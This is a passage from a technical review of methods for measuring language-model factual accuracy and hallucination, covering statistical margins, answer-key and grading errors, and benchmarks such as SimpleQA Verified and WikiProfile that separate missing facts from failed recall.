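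Accuracy tests whether the model gets unfamiliar facts right as often as familiar ones, and it doesn't. The error rate among attempted answers tests the weaker claim that its answers are no more likely to be false, but an answer on the shifted split is over four times as likely to be wrong. The hallucination rate comes closest to testing whether the model still declines when it doesn't know, and this rate is slightly better on the shifted split. Reading it as the chance that an answer is false would wrongly suggest that the model's answers are more reliable on unfamiliar facts.

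The lower rate doesn't prove that the model became more cautious, though. Suppose that when it fails, the model gives a wrong answer 70% of the time if one wrong answer has a high probability, but only 30% of the time if no answer stands out. If half its familiar failures are of the first kind, its hallucination rate is 50%. If only a quarter of its shifted failures are, the rate is 40%, even though the model handles each kind of failure as before. An evaluator who can see the model's probabilities can check for this by comparing familiar and shifted failures in which the top answer was about equally probable.

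### Margins of error

For two rates $r_1$ and $r_2$, measured on $n_1$ and $n_2$ responses, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{r_1(1-r_1)}{n_1} + \frac{r_2(1-r_2)}{n_2}}$$

For accuracy, both $n$'s are 1,000, which gives a margin of 3.8 points. For the hallucination rate, they are 200 and 700, which gives a margin of 7.8 points, so the true fall could be anywhere from about 2 to 18 points. Most of this uncertainty comes from the familiar split, because the model fails on so few of those questions. Adding 1,000 familiar questions would cut the margin to about 6.1 points, while adding 1,000 shifted questions would only cut it to 7.4. Evaluators who care about abstention therefore need more familiar questions than they might expect.

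The formula assumes that the questions are independent, which they often aren't. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) found that 119 of SimpleQA's 4,326 questions asked when Colombian municipalities were founded. A model that has learned one list of founding dates may get most of these right, so they provide less information than 119 unrelated questions. If each split had 200 subjects with five questions each, and the correlation between answers about the same subject was 0.3, the variance would be 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2 times as large. The margin on the accuracy gap would grow from 3.8 to 5.6 points. The hallucination-rate gap is more fragile, since its interval would include zero if the margin were only 28% wider.

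Published margins of error are often too narrow for similar reasons. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for analysing evaluations, reports that standard errors can more than triple when the calculation accounts for repeated answers to the same question. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40% to 60% too small. The paper handles paraphrases of the same question by resampling whole questions. An evaluator with several questions per subject can likewise resample whole subjects, drawing 200 at random from each split with repeats allowed, recomputing the gap, and repeating the process a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the resulting gaps is the confidence interval.

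Repeating a test with the same questions measures only the randomness in a model's answers. Jackson and colleagues ran AA-Omniscience ten times on a sample of models, and each model's net score had a standard deviation below 0.005. That figure must be on a scale from −1 to 1, so it equals half a point on a scale from −100 to 100. They reasonably concluded that one run is enough. But all ten runs used the same questions, so the standard deviation doesn't show how much the score would change with a different sample of obscure facts. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), which introduced SimpleQA, likewise says that the benchmark's large number of questions should keep variation between runs low, but this doesn't cover a change of questions either.

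Evaluators may also want to know whether one model's gap is larger than another's. Suppose two models answer the same questions and have accuracy gaps of 50 and 45 points, each with a margin of 3.8. If they had answered different questions, the margin on the 5-point difference would be 5.3, too wide to tell the models apart. But models tend to miss the same questions, so comparing their results question by question can narrow the margin. If the correlation between their results is 0.5, the margin falls to 3.8. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for such paired comparisons and recommends reporting the correlation.

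With a margin of 3.8 points, chance is an implausible explanation for a 50-point fall, but these intervals don't show why the gap exists. The shifted questions may differ from the familiar ones in ways other than how common the facts are.

### Difficulty and guessing

Questions about obscure facts may be harder to work out as well as harder to recall. Haas and colleagues classified 7.3% of the questions in SimpleQA Verified as needing several steps, such as one about the age gap between the painter George Frederic Watts and his first wife, Ellen Terry. To answer it, a model needs two birth dates. If it recalls 80% of familiar dates and 30% of unfamiliar ones, and recalls each date independently, it will get 64% of such questions right when both dates are familiar and 9% when both are unfamiliar. A split with more of these questions will score lower even if its facts are no rarer.

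Putting the source document in the prompt, as with the translated questions, is a good way to test whether the questions or the grading contribute to the gap. If the model then answers 98% of the familiar questions correctly and 93% of the shifted ones, roughly 5 points of the gap may come from them rather than from the model's knowledge. Search can serve the same purpose. Haas and colleagues report near-perfect scores on SimpleQA Verified when models can use tools, so at most a few of those questions can be too confusing to answer. But supplying the document won't expose a wrong answer key if the key came from that document.

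The mix of answer types can also affect the gap. In the original SimpleQA, 32.8% of the answers are dates and 24.1% are names of people, so a model that is bad at dates does badly overall. Suppose half the familiar questions in the example ask for a place and half for a date, and the model gets 85% of the place questions and 75% of the date questions right. In the shifted split, a quarter of the questions ask for a place and the rest for a date, and the model gets 45% and 25% of them right. Its overall accuracy is then 80% on the familiar questions and 30% on the shifted split, as in the table. With an even mix, its accuracy on the shifted split would be 35%, so 5 points of the 50-point gap come from the mix of answers.

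Some answers are also easier to guess. If a guess is right with probability $g$, and every wrong answer is a guess that failed, then

$$\text{lucky guesses} = \text{wrong answers} \times \frac{g}{1-g}$$

With a one-in-five chance of guessing right, the 100 wrong answers in the familiar split imply about 25 lucky guesses, and the 280 in the shifted split imply about 70. Subtracting these leaves 775 and 230 correct answers, which widens the gap from 50 points to 54.5. The correction is rough because some wrong answers are mistakes the model learned from its training text, not guesses.

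### Ambiguous questions and wrong answer keys

Wrong answer keys are likely to be more common in the shifted split, because unfamiliar facts are harder to check. Question writers can check an answer about Einstein against hundreds of sources, but a minor footballer may have only one web page, which may be wrong, or may share a name with another player. Wrong keys make correct answers look like hallucinations.

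Suppose 2% of the answer keys are wrong in the familiar split and 10% in the shifted one, and the model's answers never match a wrong key. Its true accuracy is then 80/0.98 = 81.6% on familiar questions and 30/0.90 = 33.3% on shifted ones, so the accuracy gap shrinks by less than 2 points. But 33 of the 280 apparent hallucinations on the shifted split were correct answers, which lowers the hallucination rate from 40% to 37%. Wrong keys lower the scores of stronger models more, since even a perfect model could not score above 90% on the shifted split.

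SimpleQA Verified shows how much cleaning can change a benchmark. Haas and colleagues at Google cut SimpleQA to 1,000 questions and measured Gemini 2.5 Pro's score after each stage of the cleaning. The score is F1, the harmonic mean of accuracy on all questions and accuracy on attempted questions. Gemini attempted about 99% of the final set, so its F1 is nearly the same as its accuracy.

| After this stage | Questions left | F1 |
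|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 | 55.1% |
| Keep one question per source document | 3,095 | 54.3% |
| Remove near-duplicates | 2,664 | 54.4% |
| Remove sources that opt out of AI crawling | 1,855 | 55.0% |
| Balance answer types and topics | 1,218 | 54.0% |
| Remove or correct conflicting answers | 1,073 | 56.5% |
| Accept a range for numeric answers | 1,073 | 58.4% |
| Keep the hardest 1,000 | 1,000 | 55.6% |

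To find conflicting answers, they compared SimpleQA's references with the answers of several models that could search. They removed questions that were clearly ambiguous or had more than one answer, and corrected the key where they could. They dropped questions with numerical answers unless all the sources were within 5% of the key. These steps removed 145 questions, 12% of those remaining, and together with the accepted ranges raised the score by 4.4 points.

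The final score of 55.6% is close to the original 55.1% partly because Haas and colleagues later discarded 73 questions that all the leading models got right. They did this to leave room for improvement, and it lowered the score by 2.8 points. The similar scores therefore don't show that the answer keys made no difference. An evaluator who cleaned only the shifted split, without adding a difficulty filter afterwards, would make the gap look smaller. Both splits need the same checks, preferably by people who don't know which split a question belongs to.

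The difficulty filter probably also affected which models did well. At several stages, Haas and colleagues favoured questions that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all missed. GPT-4o scored 3.5 points lower on the new set than on the original, and Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, successors to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 4.0 and 4.4 points lower. OpenAI's o4-mini, which was not in the filter, scored 2.9 points higher. If an evaluator filters only one split this way, the comparison between splits will depend on which models were in the filter.

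One stage removed 809 questions whose sources ask AI developers not to use their pages. The facts in these questions should be rarer in training text, yet the table implies that Gemini answered about 53% of them correctly, compared with 55% of the questions that stayed, a difference within the margin of error. The same facts may have been available on other sites, or the developers may have collected the pages before the publishers opted out. Either way, a publisher's opt-out is a poor indicator that a fact is unfamiliar.

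### Grading errors

Most evaluators use a language model as the grader, and it may make more mistakes on some splits than on others. To find these mistakes, Haas and colleagues graded each response ten times, with the grader set to give more random output, and read the responses on which the grades disagreed most. In one, a model answered that it couldn't find a Colombian footballer named Juan Guzmán (born 1988) in the major databases. The grader sometimes counted this as a false statement and sometimes as an abstention. Other difficult cases were partial refusals and numbers that were nearly right.

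Models presumably give more responses like the one about Guzmán when a fact is obscure, so a grader that treats them inconsistently mostly affects the shifted split. If 70 of the 420 abstentions in the example were of this kind and the grader called them all incorrect, the shifted split's hallucination rate would rise from 40% to 50%, matching the familiar split's, while its accuracy would stay at 30%.

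Numbers cause a different problem. When a model answered that 2,111,532 people visited Edinburgh Castle in 2018, the original grader marked it wrong because the answer key listed 2,111,578. Haas and colleagues rewrote numeric keys to require an exact match for small counts but accept answers within about 1% for medium-sized quantities and about 5% for very large ones. This is sensible for visitor numbers, but a wider range also makes a guess more likely to be marked correct, so both splits should have similar shares of large and small numbers.

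An evaluator can correct for grading errors by grading a sample from each split by hand. Let $s$ be the share of truly correct responses that the grader accepts and $u$ the share of other responses it wrongly accepts. Then

$$\text{true accuracy} = \frac{\text{measured accuracy} - u}{s - u}$$

If the grader accepts 98% of correct responses on the familiar split but only 90% on the shifted one, and wrongly accepts 1% of all other responses on both splits, the true accuracies are 81.4% and 32.6%. The gap is then 48.9 points instead of 50. The sample has to come from both splits, because a single agreement figure for the whole test would average the error rates of the two splits. It also has to be large enough to estimate $s$ and $u$ accurately, because any error in them carries over into the corrected score.

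Changing the grader between splits or test dates adds another difference that could affect the scores. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the graders of AA-Omniscience and two other tests with GPT-5.6 Luna. Most models' scores on its overall index moved by less than a point, and the largest rise was 2.7 points. AA-Omniscience is only one component of that index, so AA-Omniscience scores may have moved more.

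### Prompts and willingness to answer

On SimpleQA Verified, GPT-5 attempted 94.6% of the questions and Claude Opus 4 attempted 35.5%. GPT-5 answered 50.9% of all questions correctly and Claude Opus 4 answered 19.2% correctly, but their accuracy on the questions they attempted was almost identical, at 53.8% and 54.1%. These figures don't show how accurate Claude Opus 4 would have been if it had answered everything, because it may have attempted mainly the questions it was best at.

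The prompt can produce similar differences within one model. For example, an evaluator might use an ordinary trivia benchmark as the familiar split and AA-Omniscience as the shifted one. Because AA-Omniscience instructs models to admit ignorance, the comparison would mix the effect of that instruction with the effect of unfamiliar facts. The extra abstentions would lower both accuracy and the hallucination rate on the shifted split.

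Using the same prompt for both splits removes that difference. Running each split twice also helps, once with permission to decline and once with an instruction to give a best guess, as Kalai and colleagues did on SimpleQA. In the example, suppose the forced run turns 30 of the 100 familiar abstentions and 42 of the 420 shifted ones into correct answers. Accuracy is then 83% on the familiar split and 34.2% on the shifted split, a gap of 48.8 points. The model had been holding back few correct answers, so excessive caution explains very little of the fall. If it had instead got 300 of the 420 right, reluctance to answer would have explained most of the apparent gap in knowledge.

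Each question should go into a fresh conversation. If one conversation contains many obscure questions, the model's earlier abstentions stay in the prompt and may make it more likely to abstain again.

### Leaked questions

If the familiar questions come from an old public benchmark and the shifted ones are new, part of the gap may arise because the model saw the familiar questions in training. Evaluators can avoid this at first by writing both splits at the same time, and they can check for leaks later if they keep part of each split private.

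AA-Omniscience v1.1 has a public and a private part. When Artificial Analysis launched it in October 2026, it compared the net scores of 86 models on the two parts. The correlation was 0.991, and the models scored an average of 0.2 points lower on the public questions, so they had no general advantage there. If leaks had raised most models' public scores by 5 points, for example, the effect would have been visible in the average difference.

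The average difference and the correlation are weaker evidence about individual models. One model with a 17-point advantage on the public questions would move the average across 86 models by only 0.2 points. The correlation is high partly because the models' scores vary so much. If their standard deviation is 25 points, a correlation of 0.991 still leaves typical deviations of about 3 points from the trend. Each model's score difference, with its margin of error, would be more useful than either summary figure.

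The timing matters more, because Artificial Analysis released a new public set with version 1.1. Models tested at the launch had presumably had little or no chance to train on it, so one would expect the two parts to agree. For version 1, Jackson and colleagues also picked the public questions so that models' results on them closely matched their results on the full set. If Artificial Analysis did the same for version 1.1, that selection partly explains the close agreement.

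The launch figures are therefore most useful as a baseline. If a model released next year scores 10 points higher on the public questions than on the private ones, the baseline makes it unlikely that easier public questions explain the gap. The comparison still couldn't detect a leak that affected both sets of questions. Developers receive the private questions whenever someone tests a model through their servers, and training on the documents behind the questions could raise both scores equally.

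### Matched questions

When the splits differ in several ways at once, a matched design is easier than checking each explanation separately. The evaluator pairs each shifted question with a familiar one that has the same template, answer type, number of steps and approximate number of plausible answers, and discards questions without a match.

Suppose this leaves 600 pairs. The model gets both questions right in 210 pairs, only the familiar one in 255, only the shifted one in 15, and neither in 120. Its accuracy is 77.5% on the familiar questions and 37.5% on the shifted ones, so the gap is 40 points, with a margin of error of 4.3 points. The other 10 points of the original gap came either from the differences that matching removed or from the 400 questions in each split that had no partner. The evaluator can compare the matched questions with the discarded ones to tell which.

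Requiring every answer to appear in the same source can also make the matching stricter. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) requires Wikipedia to support every answer in its closed-book test. The facts must also be static or tied to a stated date, such as who was US president in 1995. If both splits followed these rules, nearly every fact would probably have appeared in the models' training data at least once, and changes over time could not explain the gap. The splits would then differ mainly in how often the facts are repeated elsewhere. But such a test can't measure how models handle facts that have no Wikipedia page.

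Matching obscure and common questions on difficulty can also remove the effect of familiarity. This would happen if an evaluator paired questions that some other model gets right equally often. That model also does worse on obscure facts, so the pairing would keep the easiest obscure questions and the hardest common ones, and the gap would shrink. A safer measure of difficulty is how often people answer correctly with the source document at hand, since this doesn't depend on what anyone has memorised.

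### Regression

With many questions of varying familiarity, an evaluator can fit a regression instead of discarding those without partners. A simple version is

$$\log\frac{P(\text{correct})}{1-P(\text{correct})} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \log_{10} D + \beta_2 X_1 + \beta_3 X_2 + \dots$$

where $D$ is an estimate of how many training documents contain the fact, and the $X$'s record other features of the question, such as whether the answer is a date. If $\beta_1$ is 0.9, ten times as many documents multiply the odds of a correct answer by about 2.5. For a question the model would have had a 30% chance of getting right, the chance rises to 51%.

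*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compares several models by treating the model as a fixed effect and the questions, or clusters of related questions, as random effects. The random effects account for some questions being harder for every model. In a test with six open models and 1,497 shared questions, claims that one model ranked above another held up only after accounting for both the shared questions and the number of comparisons. An evaluator could add an interaction between model and familiarity to estimate whether one model's score drops more than another's as facts become rarer. Testing more models doesn't make up for having few questions, because familiarity varies between questions, not between models.

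The regression can only adjust for features that someone has recorded, and only if the familiar and shifted questions overlap on those features. If the answers to all the familiar questions are names and the answers to all the shifted ones are dates, the regression can't separate the effect of dates from the effect of obscurity. Errors in $D$ usually make familiarity look less important than it is, as may have happened in Born and colleagues' medical test.

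Matching and regression work less well for the hallucination rate, because it is calculated only on questions the model fails to answer correctly. Even if the two splits match perfectly, the 200 familiar questions it fails aren't comparable with the 700 shifted ones. The model usually answers familiar questions correctly, so the ones it fails may be unusually tricky or have wrong answer keys. A better approach is to model all three outcomes (correct, incorrect and declined) for every question. This keeps the full matched sets in the comparison, but it still can't show what the model would have done on a familiar question if it hadn't known the answer.

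Only random assignment removes differences that nobody thought to record. An experimenter who trains a model can randomly choose which invented facts appear once in the training text and which appear a hundred times. Outsiders can't do this with a commercial model, but they can use its training cut-off as a rough substitute. For example, they could ask for the scores of a minor football league's matches in the last season before the cut-off and the first season after it. The wording, answer type, chance of guessing correctly and obscurity of the league would all be nearly the same, and the later scores could not have been in the training text. This compares facts that were available in training with facts that weren't, so it doesn't replace a comparison of common and rare facts. If the league is obscure, the model may also get hardly any of the earlier scores right, leaving almost no gap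 to measure.

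## Telling a missing fact from a failed recall

A well-matched comparison can show that a model does worse on certain facts because they are unfamiliar, but not why it gets a particular fact wrong. Suppose an evaluator asks two models which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk, a club in Manchester, and both name the wrong band. Both answers count as the same error when accuracy is measured, but the first model never learned that the band was Oasis. The second can complete a sentence about Oasis's first gig with the name of the club, but it can't recall the band when given the club.

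A model that lacks a fact needs to be trained on more text or to search for the answer, and until then it should decline to answer. A model that has the fact but fails to recall it may answer correctly if the evaluator rewords the question or lets it reason first. A developer who mistakes a failed recall for a missing fact could pay for a larger training run to add a fact the model already has.

### How WikiProfile works

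WikiProfile is the benchmark that *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* introduces to separate the two failures. Its developers, at Google Research and the Technion in Israel, built and ran it in five steps:

1. They sampled the opening paragraphs of 10,000 Wikipedia pages. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked out names, dates and other details that the preceding text pinned down to one answer without making it easy to guess.
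2. For each fact, the same model wrote ten questions. Two keep the original passage, four are closed-book, and four are multiple-choice versions of the closed-book ones.
3. A check against Google Search looked for questions with more than one answer. If any question failed, the whole fact was out. After a final check by hand, 2,150 facts remained.
4. Thirteen models answered every question eight times with thinking and eight times without it, which produced about 4.5 million responses. Thinking here means any text in which a model reasons before giving its answer.
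5. A grader marked each response correct, incorrect, partly correct or other, where "other" includes declining to answer.

A question's grade is the number of correct responses divided by the total number of correct and incorrect ones. The model passes if the grade is above one half, so five correct responses and three incorrect ones are enough.

A fact counts as encoded if the model, without thinking, passes either of the two questions that include the passage. In one, the passage stops just before the answer and the model has to continue it. In the other, a direct question replaces the unfinished sentence. A fact counts as known only if the model passes all four closed-book questions. Two are direct questions, which ask for the detail that comes later in the passage, and two are reverse questions, which give that detail and ask for the subject.

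For the Oasis fact, the passage would describe the band's early days and stop before the name of the club. The direct questions ask where Oasis played their first gig, and the reverse questions ask which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk, each in two wordings. If a model completes the passage correctly seven times out of eight and, without thinking, gets eight and six right on the direct questions but only three and two on the reverse ones, the fact is encoded but not known. If thinking raises the reverse scores to six and five and the direct questions still pass, the model can recall the fact with thinking. If the reverse scores stay at three and two, the result is a recall failure.

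The table shows the five possible profiles and the percentage of facts in each for four models. "Encoding failure" means the same as "missing knowledge" in earlier sections.

| Profile | Encoded? | Known without thinking? | Known with thinking? | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemma 3 (27B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes | Either | 72.2 | 61.6 | 56.6 | 36.2 |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | No | Yes | 14.9 | 21.5 | 17.9 | 8.6 |
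| Recall failure | Yes | No | No | 10.9 | 12.2 | 17.6 | 31.6 |
| Inference without encoding | No | No | Yes | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Encoding failure | No | No | No | 1.6 | 4.0 | 6.8 | 23.1 |

Gemini 3 Pro encoded 98% of the facts, GPT-5 encoded 95%, and GPT-5.2 encoded 92%. Without thinking, Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall about 26% of all the facts despite having encoded them, and GPT-5 about 34%. Even with thinking, recall failures outnumbered encoding failures in all four models.

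The researchers also conclude that making a model larger improves encoding more than recall. Between the 1-billion and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3, encoding failures fell from 85% of facts to 23%, while recall failures rose from 13% to 32%. But recall failures rose only because the larger model had encoded more facts that it could then fail to recall. As a share of encoded facts, recall failures fell from 91% to 41%, so larger Gemma models did get much better at recalling what they had encoded.

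### Popular and rare facts

If rare facts are encoded but hard to recall, the gap between a familiar and a shifted split may be a poor measure of what the model has learned. The researchers compared facts from the most visited and least visited fifths of their Wikipedia pages. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones, a gap of 5 points. Without thinking, it recalled 84.6% of the popular facts it had encoded and 63.3% of the rare ones, a gap of 21 points.

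Multiplying the two rates gives the share of facts that Gemini 3 Pro had both encoded and recalled, which is about 84% for popular facts and 60% for rare ones. If the model had encoded rare facts as often as popular ones, the share for rare facts would have been 63%. Encoding therefore explains about 3 points of the 24-point gap, and recall explains the other 21.

Older studies of rare facts mostly attributed such gaps to missing knowledge. The new result is consistent with them, because smaller models still have large gaps in encoding, but it suggests that the cause has shifted for the strongest models, at least on facts like these.

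### What thinking recovers

Thinking helped most where recall was weakest. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall of rare encoded facts by 20 points and of popular ones by 11, which narrowed the gap between them from 21 points to 12.5. With thinking, GPT-5 gained 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones.

It isn't obvious why thinking should help with a question like "Where did Oasis play their first gig?", which needs no calculation. It might make the eight answers more varied, so that at least one is more likely to be right. It might let the model work out the answer, for example by reasoning that Oasis came from Manchester and that the Boardwalk was a well-known club there. Or it might help the model recall the fact.

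More varied answers would not explain the gains in models trained to think, since these models became more consistent and gave the right answer in a larger share of the eight attempts. It is harder to rule out that they inferred the answers instead of recalling them. Thinking recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that such models had encoded but not recalled directly, compared with 5 to 20% of the facts they had not encoded. For GPT-5, the two rates were about 64% and 17%. If inference worked equally well on both kinds of fact, recall would still account for most of the gain. But the researchers point out that a model that hasn't encoded a fact may also lack the related facts needed to infer it, so inference could explain more of the gain on encoded facts than the 17% suggests.

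*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman and colleagues, 2026), cited as concurrent work in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, describes two ways that thinking helps a model recall facts. Writing the extra text lets the model do more computation, and the facts mentioned in that text can make the answer easier to recall.

Telling a model to reason step by step won't necessarily have the same effect. Most of the Gemma 3 models, which the researchers could only prompt to reason, became more likely to give at least one correct answer but less consistent. Thinking can also turn some known facts into unknown ones. The profiles don't show these losses, because a fact recalled without thinking counts as direct recall even if the model fails to recall it with thinking.

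### Does WikiProfile overcount recall failures?

WikiProfile counts a fact as encoded if the model passes at least one of two questions, and as known only if it passes all of four. That difference would produce recall failures even if the passage gave the model no help. Suppose a model has an independent 80% chance of passing each question, with or without the passage. It would pass at least one of two questions 1 − 0.2² = 96% of the time and all four 0.8⁴ = 41% of the time. WikiProfile would report that the model had encoded 96% of the facts but couldn't recall most of them.

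Real answers about the same fact are not independent, so the true distortion is smaller. The published results give some idea of its size. GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded and both reverse questions for 74%, but all four for only about 65%. If the test for a known fact used just the direct questions, the share of encoded facts that GPT-5 failed to recall without thinking would fall from 35% to 17%. So about half of these failures count as failures only because the test includes reverse questions, which the encoding test doesn't have.

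There is a case for including reverse questions. Users ask questions in both directions, and on the multiple-choice versions the models did no worse on reverse questions than on direct ones. The researchers take this to mean that the models have stored the link in both directions and only fail to recall it. That is plausible, though a model can sometimes pick the right option by eliminating the other three.

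The second worry is that a model may guess the answer from the passage. A typical passage has about 100 words, and the only protection against guessing is that another language model judged the answer hard to guess. Let $e$ be the share of facts the model has really encoded and $g$ its chance of guessing one it hasn't. Then

$$\text{share that passes} = e + (1-e)\,g$$

The smallest Gemma model passed for only 14.3% of the facts, so its $g$ can't be above 14.3%. A stronger model presumably guesses better, but even if Gemini 3 Pro could guess half of the facts it lacked, its encoding rate would fall only from 98.1% to 96.2%. Guessing therefore can't explain the near-complete encoding on this benchmark, unless almost every answer is easy to guess.

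Guessing could inflate the estimate of encoded facts far more on a shifted split. If a model passed on 60% of obscure facts and could guess half of those it hadn't encoded, it would have encoded only 20%. An evaluator can estimate $g$, the share of unencoded facts the model can guess, by giving it similar passages about events after its training cut-off, where every pass must be a guess.

The third problem is that the benchmark takes its facts from Wikipedia, which is a standard part of training text. The facts come from the opening paragraphs of pages, which other websites often repeat. Even the "rare" facts are about subjects with their own page, while Zhao and colleagues found no such page for about half of the names they took from users' conversations. The benchmark's designers chose Wikipedia because they wanted facts that models had probably seen, so their finding of near-complete encoding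 applies to familiar sources. They acknowledge that the results may not hold elsewhere.

The researchers tried several changes to their method:

- They varied the pass mark. Even when a model had to give correct responses almost every time, the strongest models still encoded nearly all of the facts.
- They treated partly correct answers and refusals in three different ways, with very similar results.
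- They compared the grader with one based on GPT-5 on 4,160 responses, and the two agreed on 98.2%.
- They ran 104 tests for differences between the two wordings of each question and found none that was statistically significant.
- They repeated the comparison of direct and reverse questions without limiting it to encoded facts, and reverse questions were still harder.

These checks make it unlikely that the result comes from a faulty grader or an arbitrary pass mark. But one standard still requires passing all four questions, while the other requires passing either of two. A higher pass mark makes this mismatch worse, because it lowers the chance of passing all four more than the chance of passing one of two. The test of wordings doesn't rule out that some failures depend on the wording, since two wordings can have the same overall pass rate while different facts fail under each. A fairer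 comparison would use the same number of questions, in the same direction, with and without the passage.

### Giving the model the start of the answer

Giving the model a smaller hint than a whole passage leaves less room for guessing. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, start the model's response with the first token of the correct answer and let the model finish it. They call this First-Token Cueing, after experiments in which people who can't quite remember a word often recall it when they hear its first sound.

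They tested 16 open models, with 270 million to 72 billion parameters, on three sets of English questions. They left out single-token answers, since the hint, the answer's first token, would then be the whole answer. The hint corrected 22% to 49% of errors, depending on the model. It worked best when the model already ranked the right token highly, fixing about two-thirds of the errors in which that token was the model's second to fifth choice, but under a third of those in which it ranked below the top thousand.

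A random first token lowered accuracy by 23 points on average, and a plausible but wrong one also lowered it, so the improvement doesn't come from just starting the response for the model. The right token also contains information, which is a harder objection to answer. A model that doesn't know which city hosted the 1900 Olympics might still guess Paris if its answer has to begin with "P".

To deal with this, Sok and colleagues designed a crossed-cue control:

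1. They selected questions for which the right first token was not among the model's own likely choices.
2. They paired questions with the same type of answer, such as two questions about cities, so that the model gave both first tokens about the same probability.
3. They gave each question its own first token and then its partner's. In a pair with the answers Paris and London, each question would get both "P" and "L", and each token would be right once and wrong once.
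4. They compared how confidently the model continued after the right and the wrong token.

Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters changed its original answer on 74% of the questions after the right token and on 78% after the wrong one, so a changed answer doesn't show whether the model has the fact. Confidence is a better indicator, because the model continued more confidently after the right token than after the wrong one on 66.7% of the questions, where chance would give 50%. The other three models in this test did so on 60% to 65%.

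These rates are clearly above chance but far from 100%. If a model always preferred the right token when it had some stored knowledge of the answer and otherwise chose at random, a rate of 66.7% would mean that it had such knowledge for about a third of these questions. For Gemma 3 (12B), at 60%, it would be a fifth. This estimate is rough, since a model may also prefer the right token because it has stored a related fact, such as which country hosted the Games. But it suggests that many corrections in this group come partly from the information in the hint. Sok and colleagues are careful to call the corrected errors "cue-recoverable", not recall failures.

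First-Token Cueing results are also hard to compare between languages. In Russian, the first token is often a single letter, while in English it may be half a name. This is probably why cueing improved Russian accuracy less than expected from the models' accuracy without a hint. An evaluator who saw cueing correct fewer errors in Russian could wrongly conclude that the models lacked more facts, when the hint was only weaker.

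### Asking many times

Another approach is to ask the model the same question repeatedly without a hint. If the right answer turns up, the model can at least produce it. Sok and colleagues had two Llama models answer each question 16 times with step-by-step reasoning, and counted an error as recoverable if any of the 16 answers was right. This was true of 59% of the 8-billion-parameter model's errors and 47% of the 70-billion-parameter model's.

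One right answer in 16 is weak evidence that a model knows a fact. A model with a 5% chance of guessing correctly on each try has a 56% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁶) of being right at least once. Sok and colleagues attribute the one-in-16 criterion to WikiProfile, but WikiProfile requires more than half of the graded answers to be right, which a model guessing at that rate would rarely achieve.

Repeated sampling can also miss facts that a model has encoded. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) drew 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions from three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The questions asked for people's spouses and for manufacturers, record labels and authors. For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong.

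The researchers then tested whether the models could rank a right answer above wrong ones. For each question, they calculated

$$K = \frac{\text{pairs in which the correct answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer}}$$

The answers received two kinds of scores. External scores use only the probabilities the model gives to words, including the probability that it calls an answer true when asked. The internal score comes from a small classifier that reads the model's intermediate calculations. The classifier was trained on other questions, so it could not have learned these answers itself.

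One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine, and Gemma 2 gave "BMW" a probability of 76%. The candidate answers included two correct ones ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four incorrect ones, which makes eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. The correct answer had the higher probability of being generated in three of the eight pairs, so $K$ was 0.375. It had the higher internal score in all eight.

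Across the three models, $K$ was on average 40% higher with the internal score than with the best external one. The difference was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. When the correct answer was missing from the samples, Gekhman and colleagues added it by hand. On 9% of the questions, this answer had a higher internal score than every wrong one, even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. The figure was 7.2% when they counted only cases where the model also gave the answer a probability below 1%.

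Chance is an unlikely explanation. The 9% of questions make up about 16% of those on which every sample was wrong. A random ranking would put the added answer first that often only if there were about five different wrong answers, and a thousand samples presumably contain many more. But the classifier might rank the added answer first for another reason, such as the way it is written. An evaluator could check this by also adding a wrong answer of the same type that the model had never produced, and counting how often the classifier ranks it first.

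Internal scoring measures recognition, since someone has to supply the correct answer before the classifier can rank it. It also requires access to the model's internal calculations, which outsiders don't have for most commercial models. Gekhman and colleagues cite a related paper, *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (Simhi and colleagues, 2024), for the observation that a model may give a wrong answer despite knowing the right one.

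### Right answers in the wrong format

A model can appear to lose knowledge even when no fact is missing and recall has not failed. In *Knowing but Not Saying*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) further trained Llama 3.1 (8B) on medical exam questions and then tested its general knowledge. Its score on TriviaQA fell from 65% to 44%, while its scores on multiple-choice tests hardly changed. The usual explanation for the drop would be that the medical training made the model forget.

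The TriviaQA score used exact match, which accepts an answer only if it has the same words as the key, so a correct name inside a long sentence is marked wrong. Chen and colleagues examined 300 questions that the original model had answered correctly and the retrained one had not. In 77.3% of them, the retrained model failed because of the format or length of its response, as it had learned to give an option and an explanation. If the 300 questions are typical, format or length accounts for about 16 of the 21 points lost.

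Adding four worked examples to the prompt recovered 90% of the 300 cases, or 270. Only 232 of the 300 were format problems, so the examples must also have fixed at least 38 of the other 68. Some of those 38 were probably correct answers that the exact match had rejected for other reasons, but others may have been recall failures.

Treating these losses as missing knowledge would have led to the wrong remedy, training on more general text. When Chen and colleagues mixed 10,000 passages of such text into the medical training, the TriviaQA score fell further, to 33%. When they instead used the same passages to keep the model's predictions close to those of the original, the score rose to 52%.

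### Checking the criteria on invented biographies

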